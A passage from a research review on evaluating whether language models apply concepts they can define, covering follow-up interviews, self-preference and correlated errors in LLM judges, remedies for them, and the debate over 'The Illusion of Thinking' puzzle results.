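| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% | 75% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-Math | 82% | 38% | 42% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 90% | 8% | 55% | 34% |

The large gaps on MATH are probably misleading. The sample reports for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B list the same percentages under different kinds of question. GPT-4o scored 99% on questions about its reasoning and 17% on requests for clarification, and Llama scored 89% and 7%. The interviewer therefore seems to have asked one kind of question after right answers and another after wrong ones, so the gaps may come from the questions.

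On MINT, the success rate was 1 to 21 points higher when the first answer was right, but for DeepSeek-Math there was almost no difference. Part of the gap for the other models may exist because a model is more likely to get both the first answer and the follow-up right on an easy problem.

After answering the first question correctly, GPT-4o failed only 1% of the follow-up questions on MATH and 4% on MINT. These rates are far lower than the potemkin rates that Mancoridis and colleagues report, but the tasks are easier. A model that has just solved a problem can often explain its solution by repeating what it wrote. To test whether it can use the concept elsewhere, the interviewer would have to ask for something new.

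Kim and colleagues also checked the interviewer, GPT-4o. Four of them read at least 100 samples of each of its three jobs (altering questions, giving feedback and asking follow-up questions) and found that it did them correctly about 90% of the time. When giving feedback, it sometimes criticised things the other model had got right, repeated itself, or treated the reference solution as the only acceptable one. Some of its follow-up questions concerned minor details or points the other model hadn't yet raised.

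These errors tended to occur in the same interviews. The share of interviews with correct feedback throughout fell by 1.6% by the second round and 4% by the third. If each round had been independent, it would have fallen by about 9% and 18%. An evaluator who finds one bad question should therefore check the rest of that interview.

Later systems mostly try to improve the choice of questions. *JudgeAgent* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier interviewers for relying entirely on a model's own knowledge. Its interviewer retrieves related passages from a collection of texts, writes questions based on them, and adjusts their difficulty to how well the tested model is doing. *A Multi-To-One Interview Paradigm for Efficient MLLM Evaluation* (2025) also adjusts the difficulty, but uses several interviewers, which select questions from an existing pool.

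Shi and colleagues tested their system only indirectly. After each interview, it wrote advice for the other model, which then retried the same benchmark questions. GPT-4.1's accuracy on medical exam questions rose from 85.0% to 92.4%. This suggests the advice was useful, but it doesn't show that the interviewer's questions were clear or its grades correct, because advice based on a model's mistakes can also hint at which answers to change.

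Adjusting the difficulty helps find where a model starts to fail, but it makes raw failure rates hard to compare between models. A strong model given hard questions may fail as often as a weak model given easy ones. To compare potemkin rates, an evaluator should give every model the same follow-up questions, even if an interviewer helped write them.

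## When a model grades its own answers too kindly

A model that grades its own answers may accept too many wrong ones, for two reasons. One is self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own output higher than its quality warrants, which leads it to accept mistakes it would reject in another model's answer. The other is a misunderstanding that affects both the model's answers and its grading. For example, a model that writes 5-8-5 haikus and accepts them as correct will accept another model's 5-8-5 haikus just as readily.

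Using a different model as the judge doesn't fully solve the problem, because the new judge may have the same misunderstanding. Researchers call these shared mistakes correlated errors.

Suppose a model answers 100 follow-up questions and gets 30 wrong. The table shows what four invented judges would report:

| Judge | Wrong answers rejected, out of 30 | Right answers rejected, out of 70 | Measured failure rate |
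|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial, but sometimes mistaken | 24 | 7 | 31% |
| The model itself, favouring its own output | 18 | 2 | 20% |
| The model itself, with a misunderstanding that caused 15 of the wrong answers | 12 | 7 | 19% |
| A related model that would have made 10 of the same mistakes | 16 | 7 | 23% |

Self-preference, shared misunderstandings and correlated errors all make the failure rate look too low when a model grades its own answers, so the rate alone can't show which of them is responsible. A misunderstanding can also make the rate look too high when the judge grades another model's work, since a judge that expects haikus to follow a 5-8-5 syllable pattern will reject correct ones.

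Self-preference is another reason to calibrate a judge on the tested model's own answers. If people calibrated the self-favouring judge on other models' answers, and it graded those as accurately as the impartial judge does, the correction formula would change its estimate from 20% to 14%, even further from the true 30%.

### Why self-preference is hard to measure

A good model should often prefer its own answers, so counting how often it does is not enough to show that it grades them too kindly. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer doctors' questions and then rank all the answers. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the eight judges together also ranked its answers first, by a wide margin.

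Answer quality can also hide a judge's bias. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of open models choose between pairs of answers. No judge saw its own output, but some answers came from a smaller model in its family. The Qwen judge looked biased because it gave Qwen's answers 16 percentage points more support than it gave the other families' answers, while the Yi judge looked fair because it gave Yi's answers slightly less support than the rest.

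Comparing different judges' verdicts on the same answers shows that the Qwen and Yi families each gained 7.6 points when the judge came from the same family. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of their comparisons under the Qwen judge and 54.4% under the other judges, counting ties as half a win. Yi's won 49.7% under the Yi judge and 42.1% under the others. Yi's answers were weaker, which had concealed this advantage.

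Comparing judges on the same answers also guards against mistaking hard-to-see errors for self-preference. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking difficult mathematics, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in its own solutions. GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so those errors may have been harder to see.

A judge also tends to be least reliable on the questions it answered wrongly. If it couldn't answer a question correctly, it may not be able to grade answers to it correctly either, and may choose between them almost at random. These are the questions on which self-preference does harm, so near-random choices will often look like self-preference.

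### Comparing two equally wrong answers

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this uncertainty. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong, or worse than a competitor's, and measured the probability that the judge would still vote for it. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also wrong, kept the competitor the same, and measured again. Only the difference counts as self-preference:

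*P*(judge votes for its own wrong answer) − *P*(judge votes for another model's wrong answer).

They applied this control to four earlier studies, covering 37,448 pairs of answers. On average, it accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods had measured, and about half of the results lost their statistical significance. These are some of the results on MMLU:

| Judge | Votes for its own wrong answer | Excess over another model's wrong answer |
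|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5% | +0.3 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.7% | −12.6 points |

Seven of the 11 judges still significantly favoured their own answers on MMLU, the benchmark from which Mancoridis and colleagues' self-graded procedure starts. The average reduction of 89.6% in apparent bias therefore doesn't mean that every judge is nearly impartial, or that a tenth of each judge's apparent bias is real. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, the average reduction was 98.8%, but it was more than 100% for seven of the 11 judges because they favoured the other model's wrong answer over their own. Qwen2.5 72B still had an excess of 20 points, though this figure is based on only 20 wrong answers.

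Roytburg and colleagues attribute the part that disappears to uncertainty. Some of it could instead come from shared misunderstandings, since a judge that confidently makes the same mistake as another model will also vote for that model's wrong answer. They repeated the analysis using only answers that made the same mistake as the judge's, and the results were similar but noisier. This is the fairest comparison because only the author of the error changes.

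Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong answer over a better one about two-thirds of the time. Someone who relied on its votes would be misled equally often whether the cause was guesswork or favouritism.

### Criteria that a program can check

A judge might be less biased if it only has to decide whether an answer meets a specific criterion. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with criteria that a program can check, so they knew the correct verdict in every case. Some criteria came from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions such as "no commas". Others were 5,685 tests for programming problems in LiveCodeBench, and the judge had to say whether a piece of code would pass each one.

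Twelve models served as both writers and judges. For each judge, Pombal and colleagues considered only criteria that the output had failed and calculated how often the judge wrongly passed it. Their measure is the ratio

(false-pass rate for the judge's own output) / (average false-pass rate for output from unrelated models).

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On IFEval the ratios ran from 0.98 to 1.47, and most were too close to 1 to rule out chance. On LiveCodeBench some were much larger:

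| Judge | Accuracy of its verdicts | Ratio, all outputs | Ratio, hardest outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.2 | 13.7 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 6.0 | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

GPT-5's ratio is striking, but it is based on few errors because GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge. A judge that wrongly passes 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of other models' has a ratio of 20, and so does one that wrongly passes 2% and 0.1%. A judge that wrongly passes 60% of its own failures and 50% of other models' has a ratio of only 1.2, but it would distort a failure rate far more.

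GPT-5's bugs may also be unusually hard to find. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the outputs by how accurately all 12 judges graded them. The last column of the table shows the outputs that were hardest to grade. GPT-5's ratio stayed high for these outputs, but most of GPT-oss-120B's apparent bias disappeared. GPT-oss-120B was also more lenient towards code by GPT-5, its relative, than towards its own, with a ratio of 9.0. Subtle bugs or shared blind spots would explain this leniency better than a preference for its own work.

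Self-preference can distort a model's final score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with written criteria. The benchmark has no answer key for whether a response meets each criterion, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five models from different families. After adjusting for each judge's general strictness, they found that GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by 10.9. The Llama judges showed no self-preference. A difference of four points can easily change the order of leading models.

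### One answer, eight judges

Ansari and colleagues' medical study, from Stanford, used newer models and a simpler measure. It included two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, and collected 13,760 judgments in all. In the main test, the models answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being shown which model had written each one.

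To measure self-preference, Ansari and colleagues took the average place that the seven other judges gave an answer and subtracted the place that its own author gave it. On average, judges put their own answers 1.22 places higher, when the most an answer can move is seven places. All eight judges favoured themselves. The study also includes two other measures, which often disagree with the first:

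| Judge | Places higher than other judges ranked it | Score for its own answers minus other judges' scores (0–5 scale) | Share of competing answers it ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers much lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them more than two places higher. A strict judge can do both by giving its own answer a low score and every other answer an even lower one. Qwen 3.5 122B was generous to its own answers, but they were too weak to win many comparisons.

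This matters for potemkin rates because they depend on whether an answer passes, not how it ranks. If Terra graded follow-up questions as strictly as it scored these answers, it could overcount its own failures despite ranking its own work highly. The figure of 1.22 places can't be converted into a number of missed failures.

The researchers repeated the test on 200 of the questions, this time naming the author of each answer. Self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The judges must therefore have been responding to something in the answers, and hiding the names had not suppressed a larger bias.

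A model may rank its own answer highly without favouritism, because it presumably applies the same standards when it writes an answer as when it grades one. If those standards are sound, the high ranking may sometimes be correct. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so nobody yet knows whether the models that wrote them or the other judges graded them more accurately.

### A test without a writing style

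Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, got a different result by having models choose story ingredients instead of writing. Ten models each chose 20 ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences about events, characters, settings and style. Each model did this 30 times. The same ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence, without knowing which model had made each one.

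Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than those of other models. Kimi K2.6 rated its own 1.09 points higher, but nearly every judge rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues therefore adjusted for how good each model's selections were and how strict each judge was. They also excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score or one next to it. After these changes, the judges favored their own selections by an average of 0.003 points.

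Individual judges can be biased even if the average effect is zero. When the researchers kept all ten judges and let the effect differ between them, the average was again not significant, but individual judges varied widely around it, with a spread of about 0.4 to 0.6 points. Some may have favoured themselves while others did the reverse.

In a second experiment, the judges saw each selection described either as "your own selection" or as the work of another language model. Half of the labels were false. The "own" label produced scores 0.43 points higher than the "other" label, and who had really chosen the ingredients made no significant difference. Six of the ten judges both raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another's. Labels also changed scores in a smaller test with research proposals, though proposals labelled as the judge's own got slightly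 lower marks for feasibility.

### Why the results differ

The Stanford judges favoured their own work when the authors weren't named, and naming them changed little. The judges of story ingredients showed no such preference on average until labels identified which work was theirs. The experiments differ in at least three ways that could explain the different results.

First, the Stanford judges read text that a model had written, and such text carries a recognisable style. With the story ingredients, the sentences were the same for everyone, although each model's choices still had a pattern. A simple program could identify the model from its selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. Awuni and colleagues found that judges preferred text that was more predictable to them, and allowing for this reduced the same-family effect by 61%. Style is probably not the whole explanation,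 since Pombal and colleagues still found self-preference when they compared outputs that were similarly predictable to the judge.

The studies also differed in whether the model wrote and judged by the same standard. In the Stanford study, a model tried to write a good medical answer and then judged which answers were good. In the story experiment, it chose ingredients that seemed useful and then scored them for originality, coherence and two other qualities. A model that applied its own standards consistently would therefore favour itself more in the Stanford study.

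The labels also differed. The words "your own selection" clearly identify the choice as the judge's own, whereas the Stanford judges saw the names of real models and weren't told which name was theirs. A model doesn't always know what it is called, and a name such as Claude or GPT also has a reputation.

A few studies have found no self-preference, including Lin's comparison of cheap judges with rubrics. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), a judge's verdicts on its own summaries were within 1.5 points of the other judges' verdicts. Only one model in that study judged its own summaries, and the study could have missed a small effect.

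### When the judge makes the same mistake

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that models repeat their own errors. Six small models answered questions about medical images, then judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model wrote each one. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher, after allowing for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. At those odds, a judge that accepted half of other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

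This could be self-preference, so the researchers asked the models to solve the questions again without seeing the first answer. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer was the same as the original error or compatible with it. Self-preference can't explain errors that recur when the model doesn't see its first answer, so most of these errors were probably stable misreadings of the image. The models were small, open and working on images, and the rate could be quite different for large models judging text.

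Different models also make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

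In the same study, this distorted grading when the researchers used one model's answers as the answer key. Weaker models' scores came out too high because the key contained some of the same mistakes. Stronger models' scores came out too low because they lost points wherever they were right and the key was wrong. In the extreme case, a model that always judged its answer by solving the question again, and always reached the same result, would give itself full marks.

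In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found a similar distortion when judges graded free-text answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B, a smaller model in the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

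### Which remedies work

Where a program can grade the answers, it is the safest choice, because it doesn't generate answers that its grading could favor. Pombal and colleagues could detect false passes on LiveCodeBench only because running the tests had already shown that the code failed, and an evaluator who can run such tests doesn't need a model judge. But someone other than the tested model should write the program, because a model that misunderstands haikus may also write a checker that looks for 5-8-5 syllables instead of 5-7-5.

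An outside judge is the natural choice for grading free text because it can't favour its own output. It can still favour models from its own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points in Awuni and colleagues' study, so it should come from a different family than the model being graded. Even a judge from a different family isn't guaranteed to be independent, as Goel and colleagues' results show. If there is an official answer, giving it to the judge helps more than changing the judge, as it did in Lin's study.

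Panels of judges reduce self-preference, but by less than their size suggests. When five models from different families voted on the LiveCodeBench criteria, the ratio for GPT-5's output fell from 20.2 to 4.2. Four of the five voters were other models, so much of what remained may reflect bugs that all the judges found hard to spot.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) calculated how much independent information a panel of judges provides, using the same formula that applies to related follow-up answers. When nine judges from seven model families classified how pairs of sentences relate, their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to only 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best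 member was right 71.8% of the time. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points.

Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, but people disagreed on many of the questions, so some of the judges' "errors" may be defensible. The pattern also appeared on a different task, where judges chose the better of two responses. Finding the best judge requires human grades, but even without them, a panel protects against accidentally picking a bad one.

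Unanimous agreement among judges is also weaker evidence than it seems. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors. Changing the type of judge may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of another kind of automated judge.

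Hiding authorship is easy and prevents the label effect that Chae and colleagues found. The prompt should not tell a model that it is grading its own work, and the grading should take place in a fresh session. But hiding authorship doesn't change the style of the text. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open models which LiveCodeBench outputs were their own. The ratio was 1.88 for outputs that a judge recognised as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't. Rewriting answers in a neutral style might therefore help, as long as it doesn't repair the mistakes.

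Rubrics do little to reduce self-preference. The Stanford judges favoured their own answers by 1.26 places without a rubric, almost the same as with one. Grading each answer separately does seem to help, since Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference when judges had to pick the better of two answers. Asking the judge to reason for longer did not help in their tests, and Roytburg and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning reduced the bias in some models but increased it in others.

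Another approach is to adjust the judge's verdicts afterwards. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) does this so that the verdicts are equally well calibrated for different groups of answers, such as those from the judge's own model family and those from others. The method reduced biases between such groups and improved the judge's predictions on tests where judges chose between two answers.

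Jin and colleagues had some success with asking the model a more specific question than whether an answer was right. They had it identify a detail that would distinguish the answer from an alternative, then look for that detail in the image without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but also overturned 12.1% of the right ones. The equivalent for a haiku is to ask for the number of syllables in each line and compare the counts with 5, 7 and 5, because a model that has the wrong pattern for a haiku can still count syllables correctly.

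An evaluator who has to let a model grade itself can measure how lenient it is. People identify 50 of the model's wrong answers and 50 wrong answers by other models to the same questions. The model then grades all 100 without being told who wrote them. Suppose it marks 60% of its own answers correct and 30% of the others. The 30-point difference has a margin of error of about 19 points, so it is unlikely to be chance, but it could come from self-preference or from a misunderstanding that the other models don't have. If another model rewrites the 50 answers with their mistakes intact and the judge still accepts 60%, a misunderstanding is the likelier cause. Whatever the cause, the judge rejects about 40% of its own wrong answers, and this specificity can be used to correct the failure rate.

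## Working out what a failed follow-up shows

A model may fail a follow-up question because it misunderstands the concept, because the question is impossible, because the grade is wrong, or because it made a slip that it won't repeat. An evaluator can usually narrow down the cause with six checks, starting with the easiest and stopping when one explains the failure.

1. Is the question sound and solvable? Someone should solve it under the same conditions as the model.
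2. Is the grade right? A person should read the answer, even if a program graded it. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, print a checking program for a puzzle with red and blue checkers. The rules let a checker jump only over one of the other colour, but the program accepts a jump over either, so it could pass illegal solutions.
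3. Does the error recur? The evaluator should repeat the question about ten times in fresh sessions, using a setting that lets the answers vary. If the model fails all ten times, its true failure rate on that question is probably above 74%.
4. Does the error disappear when the model can reason at length or use a tool? If longer reasoning fixes it, the model could apply the concept but didn't do so by default. If only a tool fixes it, the tool may have supplied the missing skill.
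5. Does the task need another skill, such as counting syllables? The evaluator should test that skill separately, without mentioning the concept.
6. Does one wrong rule explain the model's answers on other tasks? If so, the model probably has a consistent misunderstanding.

Repeating the question matters because evaluators usually choose which failures to examine after seeing the results. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of slipping on each of 100 tasks every time it attempts them. It will fail about ten tasks, then pass about nine of those on a second attempt. If the model instead always fails the same ten tasks, it will fail all ten again.

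The model's written reasoning can suggest where it went wrong, but isn't a reliable record of how it reached its answer. Ananya describes multiplication tests in which models gave the right product after completely wrong intermediate steps.

### A failed haiku

Suppose that a model defines a haiku correctly and then writes this one about friendship:

*Old friend at the door / we talk until the lantern dies / snow fills the footprints*

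The second line has eight syllables instead of seven. The task is solvable, since changing "until" to "till" fixes the poem. The grade is also right, although it would be debatable if the line ended with "until the fire dies", because some people pronounce "fire" as one syllable and others as two.

The evaluator then asks for ten more haikus. Suppose four are wrong, with second lines of 6, 8, 8 and 9 syllables. A model using a 5-8-5 pattern would have aimed for eight every time, so poor counting is a more likely explanation. To test this, the evaluator can ask how many syllables the line about the lantern has. If the model answers seven, it has miscounted. If it answers eight but still calls the poem a haiku, it has failed to apply its own definition.

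Finally, the evaluator can let the model write out the syllables one by one before it finishes each poem. If its haikus are then correct, the model understands the pattern but can't reliably write haikus without this help.

### A failed payoff table

Mancoridis and colleagues' prompt for a symmetric game fails the first check, because it seems to set an impossible condition. A wrong answer to it therefore shows nothing about the model's understanding. An evaluator could allow each number to appear twice and ask again. Suppose that the model offers this game, where the first number in each cell is Player 1's payoff:

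| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses A | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Player 1 chooses B | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

In a symmetric game, swapping the players' actions must also swap their payoffs, so the bottom-left cell should be 4, 1. A program might wrongly reject a symmetric game if the model listed Player 2's actions in the opposite order, but reordering the actions doesn't make this game symmetric.

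If the model keeps making the same mistake, even with time to reason, the form of the mistake suggests a cause. The two off-diagonal cells are identical, as they would be in a symmetric matrix, so the model may have confused the two meanings of "symmetric".

The evaluator can test this by showing the model both versions of the table and asking which game is symmetric, then asking it to repair a third game. If the model chooses the version with identical cells and makes the same change to the third game, one wrong rule explains all its answers. A student who had just taken linear algebra might make the same mistake. If the model instead recognises symmetric games reliably but can't construct them, the problem is in producing examples.

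### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A dispute that began in June 2025 shows why these checks matter. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Apple gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle and steadily increased their size. Two of the puzzles became controversial:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can never sit on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
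- In the river crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also there.

Accuracy fell to nearly zero on every kind of puzzle once the puzzles passed a certain size. Near that point the models also began to produce less reasoning, although they were well below their token limit. Giving them the solution method for two of the puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop general reasoning abilities.

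Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that the models had lost marks on river crossings with six or more pairs, which are impossible with a three-person boat. Lawsen also objected that the longest Hanoi solutions exceeded the output limit of 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). At about 10 tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks needs about 41,000 tokens, and one for 13 disks needs about 82,000.

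The second objection doesn't explain why the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, since a solution for eight disks needs only about 2,600 tokens. An earlier version of Lawsen's comment made the token limit seem relevant by assuming models had to write out the whole list of moves at every step. After dropping that assumption, Lawsen argued that models choose to stop early, and quoted one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". But a decision to save space doesn't by itself explain an illegal move, and Shojaee and colleagues replied that models typically made their first wrong move in the eight-disk puzzle around move 40 of 255.

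In the revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the river crossings with six or more pairs. They kept their conclusion, because the models had already failed on smaller puzzles.

Later experiments partly supported each side. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and used only solvable river crossings. It reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. That takes 197 crossings, but they can follow a simple repeated pattern in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where far fewer sequences of moves work. In the Tower of Hanoi, it still struggled from about eight disks, even when the researchers asked for only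 a few moves at a time, so the output limit can't be the whole explanation.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, although Lawsen ran too few trials to estimate the success rate precisely. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are well known, so a model could recall one without understanding the puzzle. A correct program still shows that the model can state the method in a usable form, but not that it can carry out all 32,767 moves itself, which few people could do without a mistake.

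### Small errors that look like a collapse

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) offer a less dramatic explanation for the Hanoi results. They asked three models for the first *c* moves of a ten-disk puzzle and gave them a simple rule for choosing each move. They also numbered the disks at random so that a memorised solution would be useless. Although the models no longer had to work out a solution, their accuracy still collapsed as *c* increased.

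Raju and Netrapalli propose that a model makes tiny errors in how it weighs the text it has already processed, and that its output goes wrong when the accumulated error crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers: a noise rate *r*, and the number *q* of directions in which the output can plausibly go wrong. When *q* = 2, it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²)).

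With an invented noise rate of 0.0001, it gives these results for complete Hanoi solutions:

| Disks | Moves | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | almost 100% |
| 6 | 63 | 92% |
| 7 | 127 | 46% |
| 8 | 255 | 14% |
| 9 | 511 | 4% |

Accuracy seems to collapse even though the noise rate stays constant, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Steady small errors can therefore produce an abrupt decline, which undermines the argument by Utsho and colleagues that genuine reasoning should get worse gradually and that an abrupt decline points to pattern matching.

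The formula fitted most of the results from eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts, but a good fit doesn't prove the proposed mechanism is correct. A version with a different assumption about how errors accumulate fitted about equally well. Two of Shojaee and colleagues' results are also hard to explain this way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first Hanoi mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10 disks. It also failed a river crossing with three pairs after about four moves, which leaves few moves for errors to build up.

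A more detailed test could separate these possibilities. *LEAD* (2026) requires models to write down the state of the puzzle after every move. An evaluator can then tell whether a model chose the wrong move or lost track of where the pieces were.

We learn nothing about the models from their failure to solve river crossings that had no solution. Their failures on the Tower of Hanoi were real, but they are weak evidence that the models didn't understand the puzzle.

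### Four readings of a real failure

If a failure survives all six checks, researchers can still disagree about what it means.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models have conflicting representations of the same concept. Their evidence is that models contradict themselves about their own examples, but two of the nine models produced most of the contradictions, so conflicting representations can't be the main explanation for the other seven models' failures. A model could also contradict itself because it has a single vague representation that doesn't settle borderline cases. Repeating the questions would help distinguish these explanations. If a model accepts a slant rhyme ten times out of ten in one kind of task and rejects it ten times out of ten in another, that would be good evidence of a conflict. If it accepts the rhyme about six times out of ten in both tasks, it probably has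 a single vague representation.

Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, argues that models use separate internal pathways to explain a procedure and to carry it out. In Zhang's main example, Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, yet it could explain how to compare decimals and compared the same two numbers correctly when it worked through them as a teaching example. Zhang attributes this separation to training on next-word prediction, which rewards good explanations and good answers separately and doesn't force a model to use one to produce the other.

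This reading fits the finding that models did no better on the Hanoi puzzle when they were given the method. However, instructions sometimes do change how a model works. Gemini 2.5 Pro's addition errors followed no clear pattern until Raju and Netrapalli made it use a specific procedure, and then the errors fitted the formula. Zhang's evidence about the pathways is also limited. It relies on t-SNE, which flattens a model's internal representations into a two-dimensional picture and can distort the distances between them. Zhang studied models without tools or extended reasoning, and left open whether the conclusions hold for reasoning models.

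A third possibility is that the model has the ability but something about the test hides it. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that comparisons between people and machines should separate what a system knows (competence) from what it does under particular constraints (performance). Andrew Lampinen later gave an example involving sentences with clauses nested inside each other. Earlier researchers had concluded that people handled these sentences better than language models, but they had given only the people instructions and practice. When given a short prompt containing examples, large models did better than the people had.

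This reading can excuse any failure, so an evaluator who relies on it should name the constraint and show that removing it helps. Raju and Netrapalli did this for multiplication by having a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label each digit with its place value. Flash then did better than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. It is much harder to name a constraint that would explain why GPT-4o rhymed "out" with "soft" in a four-line poem.

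Researchers who agree on the constraint may still classify it differently. Song and colleagues count limited working memory as a fundamental failure of reasoning, but under Firestone's distinction it could be a limit on performance.

Finally, the disagreement may be about the word "understanding". In a 2023 review, Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer cited a survey in which language researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in a nontrivial sense. More test results won't settle that question if the two sides mean different things by the word, but both sides can still agree on how often a model misuses a concept it has defined correctly.

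Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Mitchell now regards AI as a form of "alien intelligence" and recommends adapting the methods that psychologists use to study babies and animals. Those methods don't assume that a subject who behaves like an adult human thinks like one.

### Why didn't reasoning models do better?

It is still unclear why the reasoning models in Mancoridis and colleagues' study did no better than their predecessors on the self-graded test, despite being far more coherent.

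The fairest comparison is between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. R1's incoherence score was about a third of V3's, yet its self-graded failure rate was higher (0.50 against 0.38). If R1 answered 95% of its questions correctly and V3 answered 85%, Youden's *J*, the measure of grading ability, would have to be 0.53 for R1 and 0.73 for V3 to produce the published rates. R1 could therefore have been better than V3 at answering questions but worse at grading.

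R1 may have inserted subtler errors, or reasoned for so long that it found nonexistent faults in correct answers. Shojaee and colleagues saw something similar on easy puzzles, where reasoning models often found the right solution early and then kept exploring wrong ones.

Having each model grade both its own set of answers and the other's would help find the cause. If both models do badly on R1's set, the likely cause is the set's questions or planted errors. If R1 does badly on both sets, its grading is the problem.

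Reasoning may also help with some concepts more than others. On the hand-built benchmark, R1 misclassified 9% of the game theory examples, compared with V3's 23%, but it misjudged more of the Reddit posts, 41% to V3's 35%. Step-by-step calculation can show that a strategy is dominated, but it can't settle whether an anxious boyfriend is showing naive cynicism. R1 also failed 13 of its 23 edits in literature and psychology, while V3 failed only 5. These samples are small, and reading the 13 failures would be more useful than guessing at the cause.

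### How far the old results apply today

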